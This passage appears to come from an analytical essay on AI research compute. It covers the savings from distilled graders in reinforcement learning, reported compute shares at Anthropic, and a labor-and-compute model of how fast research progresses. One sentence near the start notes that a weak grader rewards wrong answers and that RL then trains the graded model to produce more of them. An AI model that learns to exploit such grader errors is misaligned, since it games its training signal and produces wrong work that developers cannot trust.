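Replacing a large grader with a distilled one can greatly reduce the compute used in RL. By the count used earlier, RL takes about 10N operations per token for a model with N active parameters, or 200 billion for a model with 20 billion. A grader with 100 billion parameters that reads every token adds another 200 billion, while a distilled grader with 10 billion adds 20 billion. The distilled grader therefore cuts the total from 400 billion to 220 billion operations per token, a saving of 45%. This saving isn't available where a program can check the answers, because there is no large grader to replace.

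Errors limit this use of students. A weak grader rewards some wrong answers, and RL then trains the graded model to produce more of them. A mistake by a model that plans experiments can waste far more compute than the model itself uses, so a developer has good reason to use its best model for planning.

Few figures are available on how much research compute goes to running models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report three things, including compute allocation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that AI-driven research used about 12% of its research compute, and safety work about 6%, from July 13 to 20, 2026.

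If the whole 12% went to running the models, and a student model did 70% of that work with a fifth of the compute, it would free 6.7% of research compute, enough for the rest of research to grow by about 8%. This probably overestimates the saving for July, because the 12% may include experiments that the models started. But the share spent on running models could rise quickly. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently been doubling about every month. That pace would mean a 4,000-fold increase in a year, so it has to slow down soon, but the July figure may already be out of date.

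Researchers can also test ideas on small models instead of large ones. Denain and Wu found that experiments take up most of the compute at AI companies, and an experiment on a model with a tenth of the parameters takes about a tenth of the compute for the same number of tokens. But the result may not hold at full size. Epoch AI notes that developers often need large amounts of compute to test whether a new method scales, and that some innovations, such as the Transformer architecture behind current language models, bring bigger gains as training compute increases. A distilled model may also respond differently to a new training method than a model trained without a teacher, because it has already learned from a finished model.

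### How far extra compute speeds up research

More research compute does not speed up progress in proportion unless compute is the only thing holding research back. One simple model comes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, as described by Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*:

pace of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labor includes work by AI as well as by people. With labor constant, 37% more research compute multiplies the pace of progress by 1.37^0.45 = 1.15, a 15% increase. At that pace, a year's progress would take about ten and a half months. The table compares this with two extreme assumptions.

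| What limits research | 37% more research compute | 67% more research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Only labor and ideas | No change | No change |
| Both, as in Greenblatt's model | 15% faster | 26% faster |
| Only compute | 37% faster | 67% faster |

The middle row is the most plausible, though the exponents are uncertain. Tadepalli argues that progress needs both researchers and compute, because researchers supply the ideas worth running and need compute to find out which ones work. Epoch AI gives compute more weight, considering it the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. It notes that OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed scaling laws and reasoning models. But such companies can also hire the best researchers, so their success can't be credited to compute alone.

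A dispute over Anthropic's recent acceleration involves the same issue. METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli replies that if AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to expand its research compute to match, so it can test the additional ideas. If labor and compute both grow by the same factor, then under Greenblatt's exponents 55% of the resulting progress comes from labor and 45% from compute. AI's share then falls from 80% to 44%.

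This argument depends on Anthropic being able to expand its research compute as fast as its labor. The fourfold yearly growth in its total spending makes that believable, but the high price of its short-term compute in the third quarter counts against it, since a company that pays more for each additional chip will expand less. If Tadepalli is right, though, compute freed by distillation is worth more now than it was before AI multiplied the number of ideas to test.

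Greenblatt's formula also suggests that a smaller student could speed up progress more by doing research than by freeing chips from serving. If AI did all the research labor, and a student did it as well as its teacher with a fifth of the compute, the same compute would supply five times as much labor. Progress would then be 5^0.55 = 2.4 times as fast, a much larger gain than the 15% from freed serving compute. Neither condition holds yet. The formula also assumes that extra labor can make up for a shortage of compute without limit. In practice, five times as many researchers with no more chips would spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish.
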